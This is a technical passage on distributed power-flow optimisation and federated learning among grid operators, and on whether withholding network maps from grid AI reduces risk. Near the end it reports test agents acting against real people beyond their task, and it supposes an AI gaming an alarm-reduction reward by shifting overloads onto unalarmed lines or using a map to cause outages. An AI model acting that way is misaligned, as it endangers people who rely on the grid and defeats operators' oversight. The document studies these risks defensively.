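Mathematicians have extended the convergence proofs to some nonconvex problems. Sun and Sun (2020), in *A Two-level ADMM Algorithm for AC OPF with Global Convergence Guarantees*, list three assumptions that these proofs share and explain why AC OPF breaks them. First, each party must find the true optimum of its own subproblem, which is unrealistic when that subproblem is a nonconvex AC OPF. The other two assumptions are that the group of variables the method updates last is unconstrained and can match any values the other group takes. In AC OPF, neither group meets both conditions. The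 regions' own voltages could match any agreed values, but they have to obey the power flow equations. The agreed values don't have to obey those equations, but a single agreed value can't match two regions that disagree.

Sun and Sun divided a standard 30-bus grid into three regions and ran ordinary ADMM with five different penalties. Four of the runs were still oscillating after 2,000 rounds. The fifth settled at a cost below a proven lower bound for the problem, which means the regions' values didn't fully match and the plan was physically impossible. An even larger penalty worked, but the theory gives no way to predict which penalty will.

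Their remedy allows some disagreement at the borders, then adds an outer loop that raises the penalty on disagreement to remove it. They prove that, under mild conditions, the method approaches either a point where no small change would lower the cost or, if it can't remove the disagreement, a point where no small change would reduce the disagreement. Neither is necessarily the cheapest plan overall, but central solvers for AC OPF don't generally guarantee that either.

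On tree-shaped distribution grids, engineers can often replace AC OPF with a convex version that has the same solution. In *Distributed Convex Second-Order Optimization for AC/DC Hybrid Distribution Systems*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for grids that combine alternating and direct current. They note that methods like ADMM still need many rounds on such problems. In their tests, a method that also uses the curvature of each region's costs converged faster than ADMM and gave more accurate results.

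### Performance on large grids

Hasanzadeh and Kargarian tested ADMM on AC optimal power flow for seven grids, five of which appear below. The cost gap is the difference in cost between the ADMM solution and the central solution.

| Buses | Regions | Tie lines | Rounds | ADMM time | Central time | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 10 | 461 | 214 s | 0.4 s | 0.04% |
| 1,354 | 8 | 62 | 427 | 2,402 s | 9 s | 0.02% |
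| 2,869 | 12 | 95 | 1,155 | 5,200 s | 50 s | 0.9% |
| 4,661 | 14 | 284 | 7,352 | 28,400 s | 332 s | 0.3% |
| 9,241 | 18 | 197 | 793 | 9,400 s | 639 s | 0.8% |

The plans are nearly as cheap as the central ones, but ADMM took 15 to 500 times as long to find them. ADMM could run faster than this comparison suggests, because the program updates the regions one after another and was written to check the test data, not for speed. The number of rounds is a more basic problem. If control centres needed half a second per round, 793 rounds would take more than six minutes, while central dispatch may run every few minutes.

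The paper's program adjusts its penalty as it runs. For comparison, the paper also tests an existing package with large fixed penalties on the same grids. On the 200-bus grid, that package met its stopping rule after 707 rounds, with a cost more than nine times the central solution's. This seems to be the same failure as in the two-region example with a penalty of 10, where the parties agree long before they have found a good plan.

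Methods that use curvature can need far fewer rounds on large AC grids. In *Distributed AC Optimal Power Flow*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divided grids of 9,241 to about 193,000 buses into 40 regions and solved them in 29 to 212 rounds. The costs were typically within 0.001% of a standard central solver's, and the distributed method was at least twice as fast in more than 60% of cases. On the largest grid, it took 37 seconds, compared with 178 for the central solver. On a heavily loaded grid of 78,484 buses, it found a solution when the central solver failed.

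A few results also show that the central plan isn't always the best one. On a 10,480-bus grid, the distributed plan was 2.6% cheaper, presumably because the two solvers settled at different local optima, but in one case with 30,000 buses and tight limits on angle differences, it cost 0.6% more.

All of these tests ran on one workstation with 48 processor cores, so they don't include the delays between real control centres. The method also needs a coordinator, and the regions have to send it more than border values. On the 78,484-bus grid, the messages in each round totalled about 5.8 megabytes, compared with 2.0 for ADMM. Over 75 rounds that adds up to about 435 megabytes, while ADMM would send 2,000 megabytes if it needed a thousand rounds.

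### Drawing the regions

The choice of borders affects speed and cost. Guo and colleagues divided a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid into 40 regions in two ways. The first grouped buses that strongly affect each other, and the second assigned each bus to the electrically nearest of 40 chosen generators. The first needed 97 rounds and an estimated 218 seconds, with a cost gap of 0.43%. The second needed 119 rounds and 2,442 seconds, with a gap of 1.10%. It took so much longer because a few of its regions were very large, and each round couldn't finish until they were solved.

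Those runs started from a workable plan. When the researchers instead started with every voltage at its nominal value, the second set of regions failed with all four parameter settings they tried, and the first set failed with only one of them. The best run took 276 rounds and had a gap of 2.92%.

The number of regions can matter even more. Hasanzadeh and Kargarian partitioned a 300-bus grid using three methods. With three regions, ADMM took 183 to 282 rounds, and the gap was at most 0.01%. With four, it took 1,156 to 5,000 rounds, and the gap was 6% to 20%. Having fewer tie lines often helped, but not always.

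Researchers generally use a map of the whole network to draw these regions. Guo and colleagues' method also uses the central OPF solution to measure how strongly buses affect each other, although they report that line data alone can also give good regions. The same regions can be reused under many operating conditions, so somebody would need the full map only occasionally. In real grids, ownership and history have already set most of the borders, which may be poorly suited to the calculation.

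### Delays and lost messages

In ordinary ADMM, every region waits for all its neighbours before it starts the next round. *Impact of Communication Delay on Asynchronous Distributed Optimal Power Flow Using ADMM* (Guo, Hug and Tonguz, 2017) compares this with a version in which a region continues as soon as it has heard from one neighbour. The comparison uses a 118-bus grid with eight regions.

The ordinary version finished in about 10 seconds when message delays were 3 to 5 milliseconds. With delays of 1.2 to 2 seconds, it took 118 seconds and had a cost gap of 0.32%. The version that didn't wait took 40 seconds under the same delays, but its cost gap was 1.52% because regions often used old information. Raising the penalty more slowly reduced that gap to 0.35% but increased the run time to 169 seconds.

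Letting regions proceed without waiting for one another helped more on the Polish grid, where some regions needed much more computing time than others. With delays of 0.3 to 1 second, it cut the total time from 104 seconds to 51 and slightly reduced the gap. In these tests, every late message was assumed to arrive eventually. Dai and colleagues (2025) describe lost messages and regions that drop out as open problems, and suggest temporarily freezing a missing region's values.

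In the two-region example, if the link fails after round 3 and both regions keep the agreed 87.5 MW, they still get 98% of the savings. But if only one of them received the last update, A might schedule an export of 87.5 MW and B an import of 75 MW. The grid would then have 12.5 MW too much generation, and frequency would start to rise. So the regions need a way to confirm which values they both have before they act on them.

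### What the messages reveal

A can work out B's costs from the messages in the example. It knows the price, the agreed transfer and the penalty, and it knows that B chose its import using the equation above. B's marginal cost at the import it proposed must therefore be

$$p + 0.1\,(b - z)$$

In round 1, B proposed 350 MW when the price and agreed transfer were both zero, so its marginal cost at 350 MW is 0.1 × 350 = \$35. In round 2, it proposed 225 MW at a price of \$30 and an agreed transfer of 50 MW, so its marginal cost at 225 MW is 30 + 0.1 × 175 = \$47.50. If A knows that B's marginal cost follows a straight line, it can work out the whole line from these two points, nine rounds before the calculation ends. The cost falls by \$12.50 over 125 MW, or \$0.10 per megawatt, from \$70 at 0 MW. Sending A only the average of the two proposals wouldn't hide this, because A could work out B's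 proposal from the average and its own.

A real region's cost curve has bends, and A would learn only one point on it per round. But if B's marginal cost suddenly became steeper at a bend, A could infer that some generator or line in B had reached its limit, though not which one.

The same problem arises with more than two regions. *Privacy-preserving Incremental ADMM for Decentralized Consensus Optimization* (2020) proves that, in a related version of ADMM, an eavesdropper monitoring every link can recover each party's marginal costs in every round. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimal Power Flow* (Dvorkin, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2019) simulates an attack on a 118-bus grid with three zones. An attacker who knew everything about a zone except the demand at one bus could work out that demand from ordinary ADMM messages, whichever bus it was. *A Privacy-Preserving Distributed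 Control of Optimal Power Flow* (2021) describes a similar leak in another distributed method.

In both of these OPF attacks, the attacker already has the zone's network map, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether someone could reconstruct a map from the messages. Faster methods may make reconstruction easier. Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that the curvature data in an earlier method can reveal how the network is connected, because its zeros show which buses have no direct link. Their own method first condenses the data into a summary of how the zone responds at its border.

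Encryption can stop eavesdroppers, but neighbours still learn something from the result. According to *ADMM Based Privacy-preserving Decentralized Optimization* (2017), even when messages are encrypted, a party's only neighbour can infer its marginal cost at the final solution, though not its whole cost function. In the example, A knows that B's final marginal cost is \$60 because its own is also \$60. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimal Power Flow with Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) applies this approach to OPF, using encryption that allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

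### Adding noise

The other main defence is to add random noise to the messages. Dvorkin and colleagues use a standard called differential privacy. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of demand data that differ at one bus by at most a chosen amount, $\alpha$. The noisy message $M$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible messages. With $\varepsilon = 1$, as in their tests, no message can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one set of data as under the other. An attacker therefore can't confidently tell them apart.

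One of the two versions tested adds fresh noise in every round, and the other draws the noise once and reuses it. The table shows how much each version raised the cost of the final plan on average.

| Protected difference in demand ($\alpha$) | Fresh noise | Reused noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 1.23% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 3.83% | 20.41% |

Reused noise keeps pushing the plan in the same direction, while fresh noise partly averages out but slows the calculation. ADMM took 59 rounds without noise and about as many with reused noise. With fresh noise, it took up to 300 on average, the limit the researchers had set.

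An attacker who sees many rounds can also average out the noise and estimate the demand more accurately. The table's costs for fresh noise are for protection against someone who sees only one round, and keeping the same guarantee over ten rounds takes ten times as much noise. The cost gaps from ADMM itself were below 1% on all seven of Hasanzadeh and Kargarian's grids, so strong privacy can easily raise costs more than splitting up the calculation does.

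### False and faulty messages

A wrong message can lead to a wrong plan even if the calculation appears to finish normally. Suppose a software fault makes B send 350 MW in every round. A adjusts until the process settles at a transfer of 350 MW and a price of \$85. The values match and have stopped changing, which satisfies the stopping rule. But A is producing power at a marginal cost of \$85 to replace power that B could produce for \$35, and the two regions together pay \$5,250 an hour more than if they didn't trade.

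A could catch this fault in round 2 using the same calculation that reveals B's costs. The first message implies that B's marginal cost at 350 MW is \$35, and the second implies \$60. They can't both be true unless something in B has changed. Privacy noise makes this check less reliable, because honest messages no longer fit a single curve either.

Each region's own limits also offer some protection. If A's model limits the tie line to 150 MW, A will never propose to export more than that. The proposals would then stay 200 MW apart and the price would rise by \$10 every round, which software could easily flag. Operators can also compare the agreed transfer with the measured flow on the tie line, and return to the last confirmed schedule if a neighbour's messages stop making sense.

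Deliberate lies can be much harder to detect. If B consistently acts as though its marginal cost starts at \$66 instead of \$70, the regions settle on 80 MW at \$58. Total savings fall only from \$1,000 to \$960 an hour, but B's share rises from \$500 to \$640 because it pays a lower price. Its messages look exactly like those of an honest region with lower costs, so someone would need independent information about B's generators to find the lie.

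### Planning for the next failure

So far, the regions have only found a plan that works while everything is in service, which isn't enough to meet the N-1 rule. In the earlier triangle of lines, ordinary OPF would accept a transfer of up to 180 MW, because the direct line would carry 120 MW and the other route 60 MW. The N-1 rule limits the transfer to 120 MW.

Central operators find such limits through contingency analysis. To include these limits in a distributed OPF, the regions would need a separate set of flows for each possible failure and have to agree on the border values in every case. Hasanzadeh and Kargarian list 186 line failures and 54 generator failures for a 118-bus grid with three regions. With the normal case, that makes up to 241 versions of every border value. Although 176 of the 186 lines lie entirely within a single region, the regions can't handle their failures separately,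 because losing a line in one region can overload a line in another.

The mathematics also gets harder. *An ADMM-based Distributed Optimization Method for Solving Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) formulates the problem in two stages, both nonconvex, and its guarantee covers only approximate local solutions. Some earlier work split the problem by possible failure instead of by region. This makes the calculation easier to divide, but the map doesn't stay private because each solver needs a model of the whole network.

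A distributed calculation could in principle have warned the Imperial Irrigation District in 2011 that losing the 500-kV line in Arizona would overload its transformers, without either side sharing its map. The district's neighbours would have had to include that failure as one of the cases. They could have numbered the case instead of naming the line, but the border values would still have shown how much power the failure pushed into the district's network. As regions plan for more failures together, they learn more about which ones would harm their neighbours' networks, even without exchanging maps.

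## Federated learning among grid operators

In federated learning, several data owners train one machine-learning model by exchanging updates to it, while each keeps its raw data. The model lasts longer than the plan regions agree on with distributed optimal power flow, which covers only the next few minutes. Grid operators could use federated learning to learn from each other's disturbance and demand records without sharing them. This limits who holds the data, but it does much less to limit what the finished model learns about the grid, and it doesn't determine what a controller can measure when it acts.

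### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, which they designed for mobile phones. Each round has four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back its new weights, the numbers that define the model.
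4. The server averages the weights, and participants with more data count for more.

In symbols, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $w_{t+1}^k$ is participant $k$'s trained copy, $n_k$ is the number of examples it has, and $n$ is the total.

Suppose utilities A and B want to predict how much demand rises for each degree above 20°C. The best fit to A's 300 hours of records is 10 MW per degree, and the best fit to B's 100 hours is 6. The shared model starts at 0, and in each round, local training moves each utility's copy halfway to its own best fit. After the first round, A has 5 and B has 3, so the average weighted by hours of records is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5. Both start the next round from 4.5, and the average rises to 6.75, then 7.88, and gradually approaches 9. If temperatures vary equally in both sets of records, 9 is also the best fit to the pooled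 data.

Averaging weights is riskier for neural networks, because very different weights can give the same output. For example, if a model multiplies two weights together, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. McMahan and colleagues saw this problem when they averaged two image-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same weights, the average was better than either one. The server therefore sends everyone the same model at the start of each round.

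### Local data and local views

"Local" can mean that raw data stay with their owner during training, or that a controller uses only local measurements when it acts. A federated model can have both properties, one, or neither.

A model's training data and the inputs it uses in operation can each be local or shared. Both are local when a charging station helps train a demand forecaster through federated learning, then runs it on its own past demand. In *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks*, a thesis from Delft, transmission and distribution operators jointly train a state estimator without pooling their data. If a control room then fed such an estimator live readings from the whole network, only the training data would be local. Neither is local if a central program receives everyone's measurements during training and the controllers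 receive each other's measurements in operation.

Controllers can act on a local view without federated learning. In the campus test by Yuan and colleagues, even the inverters that acted only on their own voltage had trained on solutions for the whole network.

### Central training with local execution

In central training with local execution, controllers usually train in a simulator, where a central program has access to everything. The program can act as a teacher, calculating the right action for each controller to imitate, or as a critic, scoring the controllers' own actions. After training, the controllers run without it.

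Several experiments apply this to the seconds after a short circuit, when generators can fall out of step. Each simulated generator has a storage unit beside it that can quickly absorb or inject power. The generator's speed changes according to

$$M\dot{\omega} = -D\omega + P_a + P_u$$

where $\omega$ is the deviation from normal frequency, $M$ is the generator's inertia, $D$ is its natural damping and $P_u$ is the power from storage. The accelerating power, $P_a$, is the generator's mechanical input minus its electrical output. It depends on the rotor angles of all the other generators and on the network between them.

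The central controller calculates $P_a$ from system-wide data and sets

$$P_u = -P_a - \alpha\omega - \beta\,\Delta\delta$$

where $\Delta\delta$ is the error in the generator's own rotor angle, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed settings. The first term cancels the disturbance, and the other two damp what remains. A simple local formula keeps only the last two terms. A learned controller adds an estimate of $P_a$ based on local measurements, having trained on the central controller's values.

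### Learning to imitate the central controller

Shahbaz, Hammad and Farraj (2025), in *An Interpretable Federated Learning Control Framework Design for Smart Grid Resilience*, tested this on a simulation of the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid with 10 generators. The controllers shared all their weights with the server, which averaged them equally. In operation, each controller received only its own generator's frequency and rotor angle, plus the time. The controllers were trained on one fault and tested on four others. The learned controllers ran some of the generators, and the central controller ran the rest. For comparison, the researchers replaced the learned controllers with the local formula.

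The table shows the average number of seconds these generators took to settle.

| Location of fault | Learned, 50% of generators | Local formula, 50% | Learned, 80% of generators | Local formula, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 11 | 57 | 140 | 500 | 100 |
| Bus 22 | 118 | 191 | 1,000 | 511 |
| Bus 29 | 76 | 10 | 400 | 63 |
| Bus 5 | 75 | 105 | 400 | 60 |

The learned controllers usually did better when they ran up to half of the generators, but did worse on all four faults when they ran 70% and 80% of them. They seem to have worked best when a central controller still stabilised much of the grid. They were also slow. Simulating 300 seconds took about 185 seconds with learned controllers on half the generators, compared with 2 seconds for the local formula.

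In *Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience*, Shahbaz, Al-Refai and Hammad (2026) made two changes. The server gave more weight to generators with more inertia, and each controller also received the rate at which its own frequency was changing. This time, learned controllers ran nine of the ten generators, and the tenth kept conventional control. The test was again a simulation, with training on one fault. A dash means that the grid didn't settle within 300 seconds.

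| Location of fault | Central controller | Local formula | Learned, without rate of change | Learned, with rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 11 | 11.5 s | 87.9 s | 82.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Bus 22 | 14.9 s | – | – | – |
| Bus 29 | 8.7 s | – | 64.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Bus 5 | 12.5 s | 75.8 s | 85.4 s | 38.9 s |

The rate of change helps because it carries information about distant generators. Rearranging the first equation gives

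$$P_a = M\dot{\omega} + D\omega - P_u$$

In this simplified model, a generator that knows its own inertia and damping could calculate the missing number without any messages. That makes the success of the learned controllers less surprising. The contribution of the inertia weights is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include equal weights under the same conditions. The weights were also fairly similar, ranging from 0.086 to 0.149.

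### Adding neighbours' measurements

A third simulation from the same laboratory used a critic instead of a teacher for most of the training. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) gave each controller measurements from its own generator and the frequencies of the two generators most strongly connected to it. The server periodically averaged the controllers' weights, and each controller then trained further on its own generator. The critic received all the controllers' observations during training, so this design has neither kind of locality.

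The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, including nine with faults they hadn't trained on, whereas the local formula failed every time. The controllers took 12 seconds on average, compared with 43 for the central controller, and used 7 to 14 times less control power.

The comparison with central control needs some caution. A controller of the same type took 9 to 15 seconds on four of these faults in the inertia experiment, although that experiment measured the generators' average settling time rather than the time until all of them had settled. The central controller also followed a fixed formula, so beating it doesn't show that a local view is better than a wide one. The researchers haven't yet tested how much each part of their method contributes, or how well it works when messages are delayed or lost.

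The controllers don't hold a model of the network, but the method needs an updated one after each fault to choose every generator's two neighbours. In a real grid, a coordinator would have to learn which line had tripped and tell the controllers which generators' frequencies to read. Those instructions would also reveal which generators are most closely connected.

### A limit that no participant can measure

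Local controllers have more trouble when they share a limit that none of them can measure. In *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, Haider and Mason (2026) simulated five dairy farms with batteries on one feeder that can carry 12 units of power. Each farm uses about 1.5 units and can charge its battery at up to 2. If two farms charge at full power, the total is 11.5, which is within the limit. If all five do, it is 17.5. But each farm's controller receives only the electricity price, the farm's own demand and its own battery level, none of which shows how many other farms are charging.

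With plain averaging, the worst overload in a run was 4.57 units on average, or 38% of the limit. Haider and Mason then gave less weight to farms that earned low rewards or contributed more to overloads, which reduced the worst overload to 0.79 units. A central controller with data from all the farms reduced it to about 0.4. The central controller's average violation over a run was 0.02, compared with 0.90 for the improved federated method. With real demand data from Finland, the new weights reduced the average violation from 12.90 to 2.26.

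The improved method still needs a wide-area view during training, because a coordinator has to observe all the farms' actions to work out which ones contributed to an overload. The remaining overloads are consistent with the limits of local voltage control.

### Four connected microgrids

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) shared only part of each model. They simulated four microgrids (small grids that can disconnect from their neighbours) under attack from false measurements. Each microgrid's controller had data from its own network and could change line reactances, storage output and exchanges with neighbours, or disconnect the microgrid entirely.

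The microgrids shared the part of the model that condenses measurements into a summary. Each kept the part that chooses actions local, so information about the number and location of its controllable devices never had to leave the microgrid. The baseline was the same kind of controller trained separately for each microgrid.

| Result on four 118-bus microgrids | Trained separately | Federated |
|---|---|---|
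| Attacked time steps detected | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| False alarms, as a share of steps without an attack | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Fall in detection when moved to another microgrid | 5.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Disconnections | 2,811 | 4,649 |

Federated training made the controllers easier to move to a new microgrid but barely improved detection. On the 30-bus version, detection rose by 0.6 points, with almost no change in false alarms.

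The extra false alarms on the larger system could be expensive. About 22% of the federated controllers' disconnections didn't coincide with an attack, and the number of unnecessary disconnections rose from about 660 to 1,030. In the simulation, a new attack had a 45% chance of starting at each step that didn't already have one. If attacks affected only one step in 1,000, the same error rates would produce roughly 142 false alarms per 1,000 steps and detect an attack about once every 1,800 steps.

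### From simulations to real grids

All of these control results come from simulations. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, goes further by testing federated learning in real time. It notes that little research had examined whether such methods are feasible for grids. In a funding call for 2027, the European Commission still asks projects to prototype and validate federated learning in energy systems at scale.

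Operators are already collaborating on AI for less sensitive jobs. National Grid is working with Britain's other two transmission operators on a shared model for analysing images of their equipment. A mistake by the model might delay a repair, but it wouldn't directly change power flows on the grid.

### When participants differ

In the two-utility example, the shared model settles at 9 MW per degree. That is close to A's best fit of 10, but 50% too high for B, which would have been better off training alone.

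More local training can move the averaged model further from the best fit to the pooled data. Suppose B's records cover a wider range of temperatures, so each of its examples constrains the slope more, and the best fit to the pooled data is 7.5. If both utilities train to their own best fit before averaging, the result is still 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, because the server weights them by the number of examples, not by how much each example constrains the slope.

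Something similar may explain why the controllers failed at bus 22 in the inertia experiment, even after training on that exact fault. Generators at least five lines away held 68% of the weight in the average, while the two nearest held 22%. Shahbaz and colleagues conclude that averaging diluted what the nearest controllers had learned. After training on other faults, the two nearest controllers pushed power in the wrong direction 60% to 80% of the time. Equal weights would have given almost the same split, 67% and 22%, so weighting by inertia probably wasn't the main problem. But the researchers didn't test unaveraged controllers on this fault, so the dilution explanation remains unproven.

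Methods designed for participants with differing data don't always help. In *SecFD-FL*, Rashid, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on demand forecasts for electric-car charging, using real data from five vehicles and five charging stations. Plain averaging of the participants' models explained 94% of the variation in the vehicles' demand. SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for differences between participants, did worse than always predicting the average demand. A safer option is to let each participant keep part of the model or retrain it locally, as in the microgrid and neighbour experiments.

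### Faulty and hostile participants

One participant can badly distort a plain average. If four utilities send values of 9, 10, 11 and 200 for the same weight, the average is 57.5. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 10.5. But if the values are 10, 10, 11 and 6, and the 6 comes from an honest utility with an unusual network, trimming discards it too. Trimming can therefore worsen the problem at bus 22, where the generators nearest the fault needed to behave differently from the others.

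Peivand and Nosratabadi combine trimming with weights based on each microgrid's rewards and detection record. In their simulation of poisoned updates, this method reduced the error in the average by 98.6% compared with plain averaging. However, the poisoned updates were easy to spot, because their distance from the honest result was 22 to 131 times the size of a normal update. In the ordinary comparison on the 118-bus system, the method's reward was about 10% lower than that of plain averaging, and its detection quality was almost the same.

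The protection also has gaps. The mathematical guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are hostile, so with four microgrids it fails if even one is hostile. The microgrids also report their own rewards and detection scores, which a hostile one could presumably inflate.

### What updates reveal

Model updates can reveal training data, much as the prices and flows in distributed optimal power flow can reveal costs. In the two-utility example, B's copy moves from 0 to 3 in the first round. Whoever runs the server can calculate that B's best fit is 6 if they know that local training covers half the distance to it.

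*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server could reconstruct parts of participants' time series from their updates to forecasting models, including models of electricity demand. On most types of model tested, the error was 2 to 10 times lower than with earlier attacks. Recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, were harder to attack. In the charging study, the best reconstruction from ordinary updates had a correlation of 0.69 with the vehicle data and 0.63 with the station data, where 1 is a perfect match.

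These attacks recover demand records rather than network maps, but demand records can also be sensitive because they can show when a household is empty or a factory is running.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In the first round of the example, A's weighted contribution is 3.75 and B's is 0.75. The utilities agree on a secret random number, say 812. A adds it and sends 815.75, while B subtracts it and sends −811.25. The server adds the two messages and gets 4.5, the correct average, without learning either contribution.

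Rashid and colleagues used this method with five participants, and the correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.04. On the station data, accuracy was the same with and without the masks, and creating the masks took about 10 milliseconds per participant per round. Other versions add more overhead. The encryption in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) increases the data each participant sends by about 12 times. In tests for *SoK* (2026), a review of methods that combine cryptography with privacy noise, aggregation took up to 95% of the running time.

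Secure aggregation is less useful for a small group. With two participants, A can subtract its own contribution from the total and recover B's. Simple masks also fail if a message is lost. Without B's message, the server has only A's masked value and can't compute the total. And if the server can't inspect individual updates, it can't use trimming to remove a bad one. *DSFL* (2025) describes a way to combine secure aggregation with protection against bad updates, using two servers and aggregating participants in groups. The method took 56 milliseconds per round, close to the time for plain averaging.

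### Why noise is costly for a small group

Participants can also add random noise to meet the differential privacy standard used in the optimal power flow tests. Peivand and Nosratabadi use a common version. Each participant shrinks its update, if necessary, so that its total size is at most $C$, then adds noise to every weight with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

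Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small departure from the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight is about $4.8C$, nearly five times the maximum size of the entire update. Averaging over a million phones would reduce the noise to about $0.005C$, but averaging over four equally weighted grid operators reduces it only to $2.4C$, so a method that works well for phones can be nearly useless for a handful of utilities.

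The available measurements come from outside the grid, but they suggest that strict privacy protection can make a shared model less useful. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), strong privacy noise cut accuracy to 58%, compared with 71% for participants training alone and 73% for a model trained on pooled data. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) reports that county-level forecasts became too unreliable when the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ fell below about 1. In simulations for *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026), joint training under strict privacy sometimes did no better than one participant working alone, and operators in that position would be better off not sharing a model.

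### What the shared model learns

The main weakness of federated learning for the design question is that it controls the movement of records, but knowledge about the grid can still move through the model. In the first two 39-bus experiments, a controller with only local measurements learned from a teacher that had data from the whole system. Some of that information ends up in the controller's weights, as it does with the learned state estimators. The 2025 version of the controller has only 768 weights, too few to hold a detailed map of a large network, but larger models could hold much more.

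Every participant also receives the shared model. If operators jointly trained a model to predict which failures cause overloads, each might use it to find weak points in its neighbours' networks, even though no operator had shared a map of its network. An intruder would need access to only one participant to copy the model, and a fault in the model could reach every site.

When participants keep part of the model private, as the microgrids do, they learn less about each other. A designer who wants to withhold network knowledge from an AI also has to test what the finished model can predict about equipment outside its area.

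## How withholding the map changes the risk of harm

Training data, messages and measurements can all carry parts of a grid map, so leaving the map file off an AI's server isn't enough to withhold it. Even if a designer keeps the whole map from the AI, the gain in safety depends mostly on how much equipment the AI can switch. A map helps a hostile system a lot if it can operate only a few pieces of equipment, because it has to choose them well. If it can operate half the grid, it could do serious damage by choosing at random.

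Harm could come from a mistake by the AI, an outsider who takes it over, an insider who misuses it, or an AI with aims its operators don't share. The map affects the risk differently in each case.

### Honest error

An AI with sound aims can still cause an outage if it can't foresee what its actions will do. Suppose an AI has to open line 1–2 in the earlier triangle for a repair. The line looks safe to open because it is lightly loaded, but opening it would overload the direct line. With the map and the live flows, the AI could predict the overload. Without either, it could still avoid the mistake if its operators had told it when to leave the line closed.

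An accurate map can only help a well-meaning AI, but the AI's goal must also give it a reason to use the map. More knowledge of the network wouldn't have made the cost-minimising program in Manoharan's tests any safer, because its goal left out the N-1 rule.

### Capture by outsiders

An intruder who takes over an AI gains its authority to act and the information it holds. If the AI has no map, the intruder controls some switches but doesn't know which ones matter. Finding out takes time, which gives defenders a chance to notice the break-in.

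How much this delay helps depends on the intruder. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports figures from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and it believes states were linked to about 75% of them. Horne also said adversaries are already establishing footholds for later use, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. A state with months to prepare can probably find network information in several places, so withholding it from one AI would be a modest obstacle to a state but a bigger one to a criminal group in a hurry.

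An AI's map of the infrastructure needs protection even if the AI can't control any equipment. An intruder who breaks into a planning assistant can copy the map and use it later, with access gained somewhere else.

### Misuse by insiders

Control-room operators and planning engineers already work with network models, so an AI with a map adds little to what they could do on their own. It adds more for an employee or contractor who is allowed to use the assistant but can't open the planning model. An assistant that answers questions in plain English also lets someone without an engineer's training use the information.

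An operator can limit this by keeping the map in a separate database that can check each user's permissions and log every query. If the map is in the model's weights instead, the operator has no reliable way to restrict it to certain users.

### Aims the operators don't share

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents under test did things their operators hadn't intended. These incidents make it hard to dismiss misbehavior by a grid AI as purely theoretical, although the agents weren't running power grids and we can't infer from them how often a grid AI would misbehave.

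An AI that wanted to cause or threaten an outage would use a map much as an intruder would. It would have advantages over an intruder because it would already have authority to act and might have months of measurements to learn from.

The unwanted aim could also be mundane. Suppose operators reward an AI for reducing the number of alarms. If it had a map, it could plan switching that moves overloads onto lines without alarms. It could still learn to do this by trial and error without a map, because every such move would earn a reward. Withholding the map would make this behaviour harder to plan, but it wouldn't remove the incentive.

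### The case for withholding

Least privilege is the computer-security practice of giving each account only the access it needs. An AI that controls one battery needs to know the battery's limits and perhaps a few numbers from a coordinator, but not how a city 200 kilometres away gets its power. Under this principle, anyone who wants to give the AI more information must show why it needs it.

Least privilege is attractive partly because nobody has to predict who will turn out to be hostile. Withholding the map hampers an intruder, a dishonest contractor and a misaligned AI alike.

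Leaks are also hard to undo. An operator can cancel an AI's authority in seconds but can't take back a map that an intruder has copied. Live measurements lose much of their value within minutes or hours, whereas the layout of a transmission network changes over years, so it is more important to keep the static map from leaking.

A saboteur needs to know which few elements matter. On a grid that obeys the N-1 rule, meaning it can withstand the loss of any single element, a hostile system without a map may reveal itself by first attacking elements whose loss does little harm.

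### Does ignorance last?

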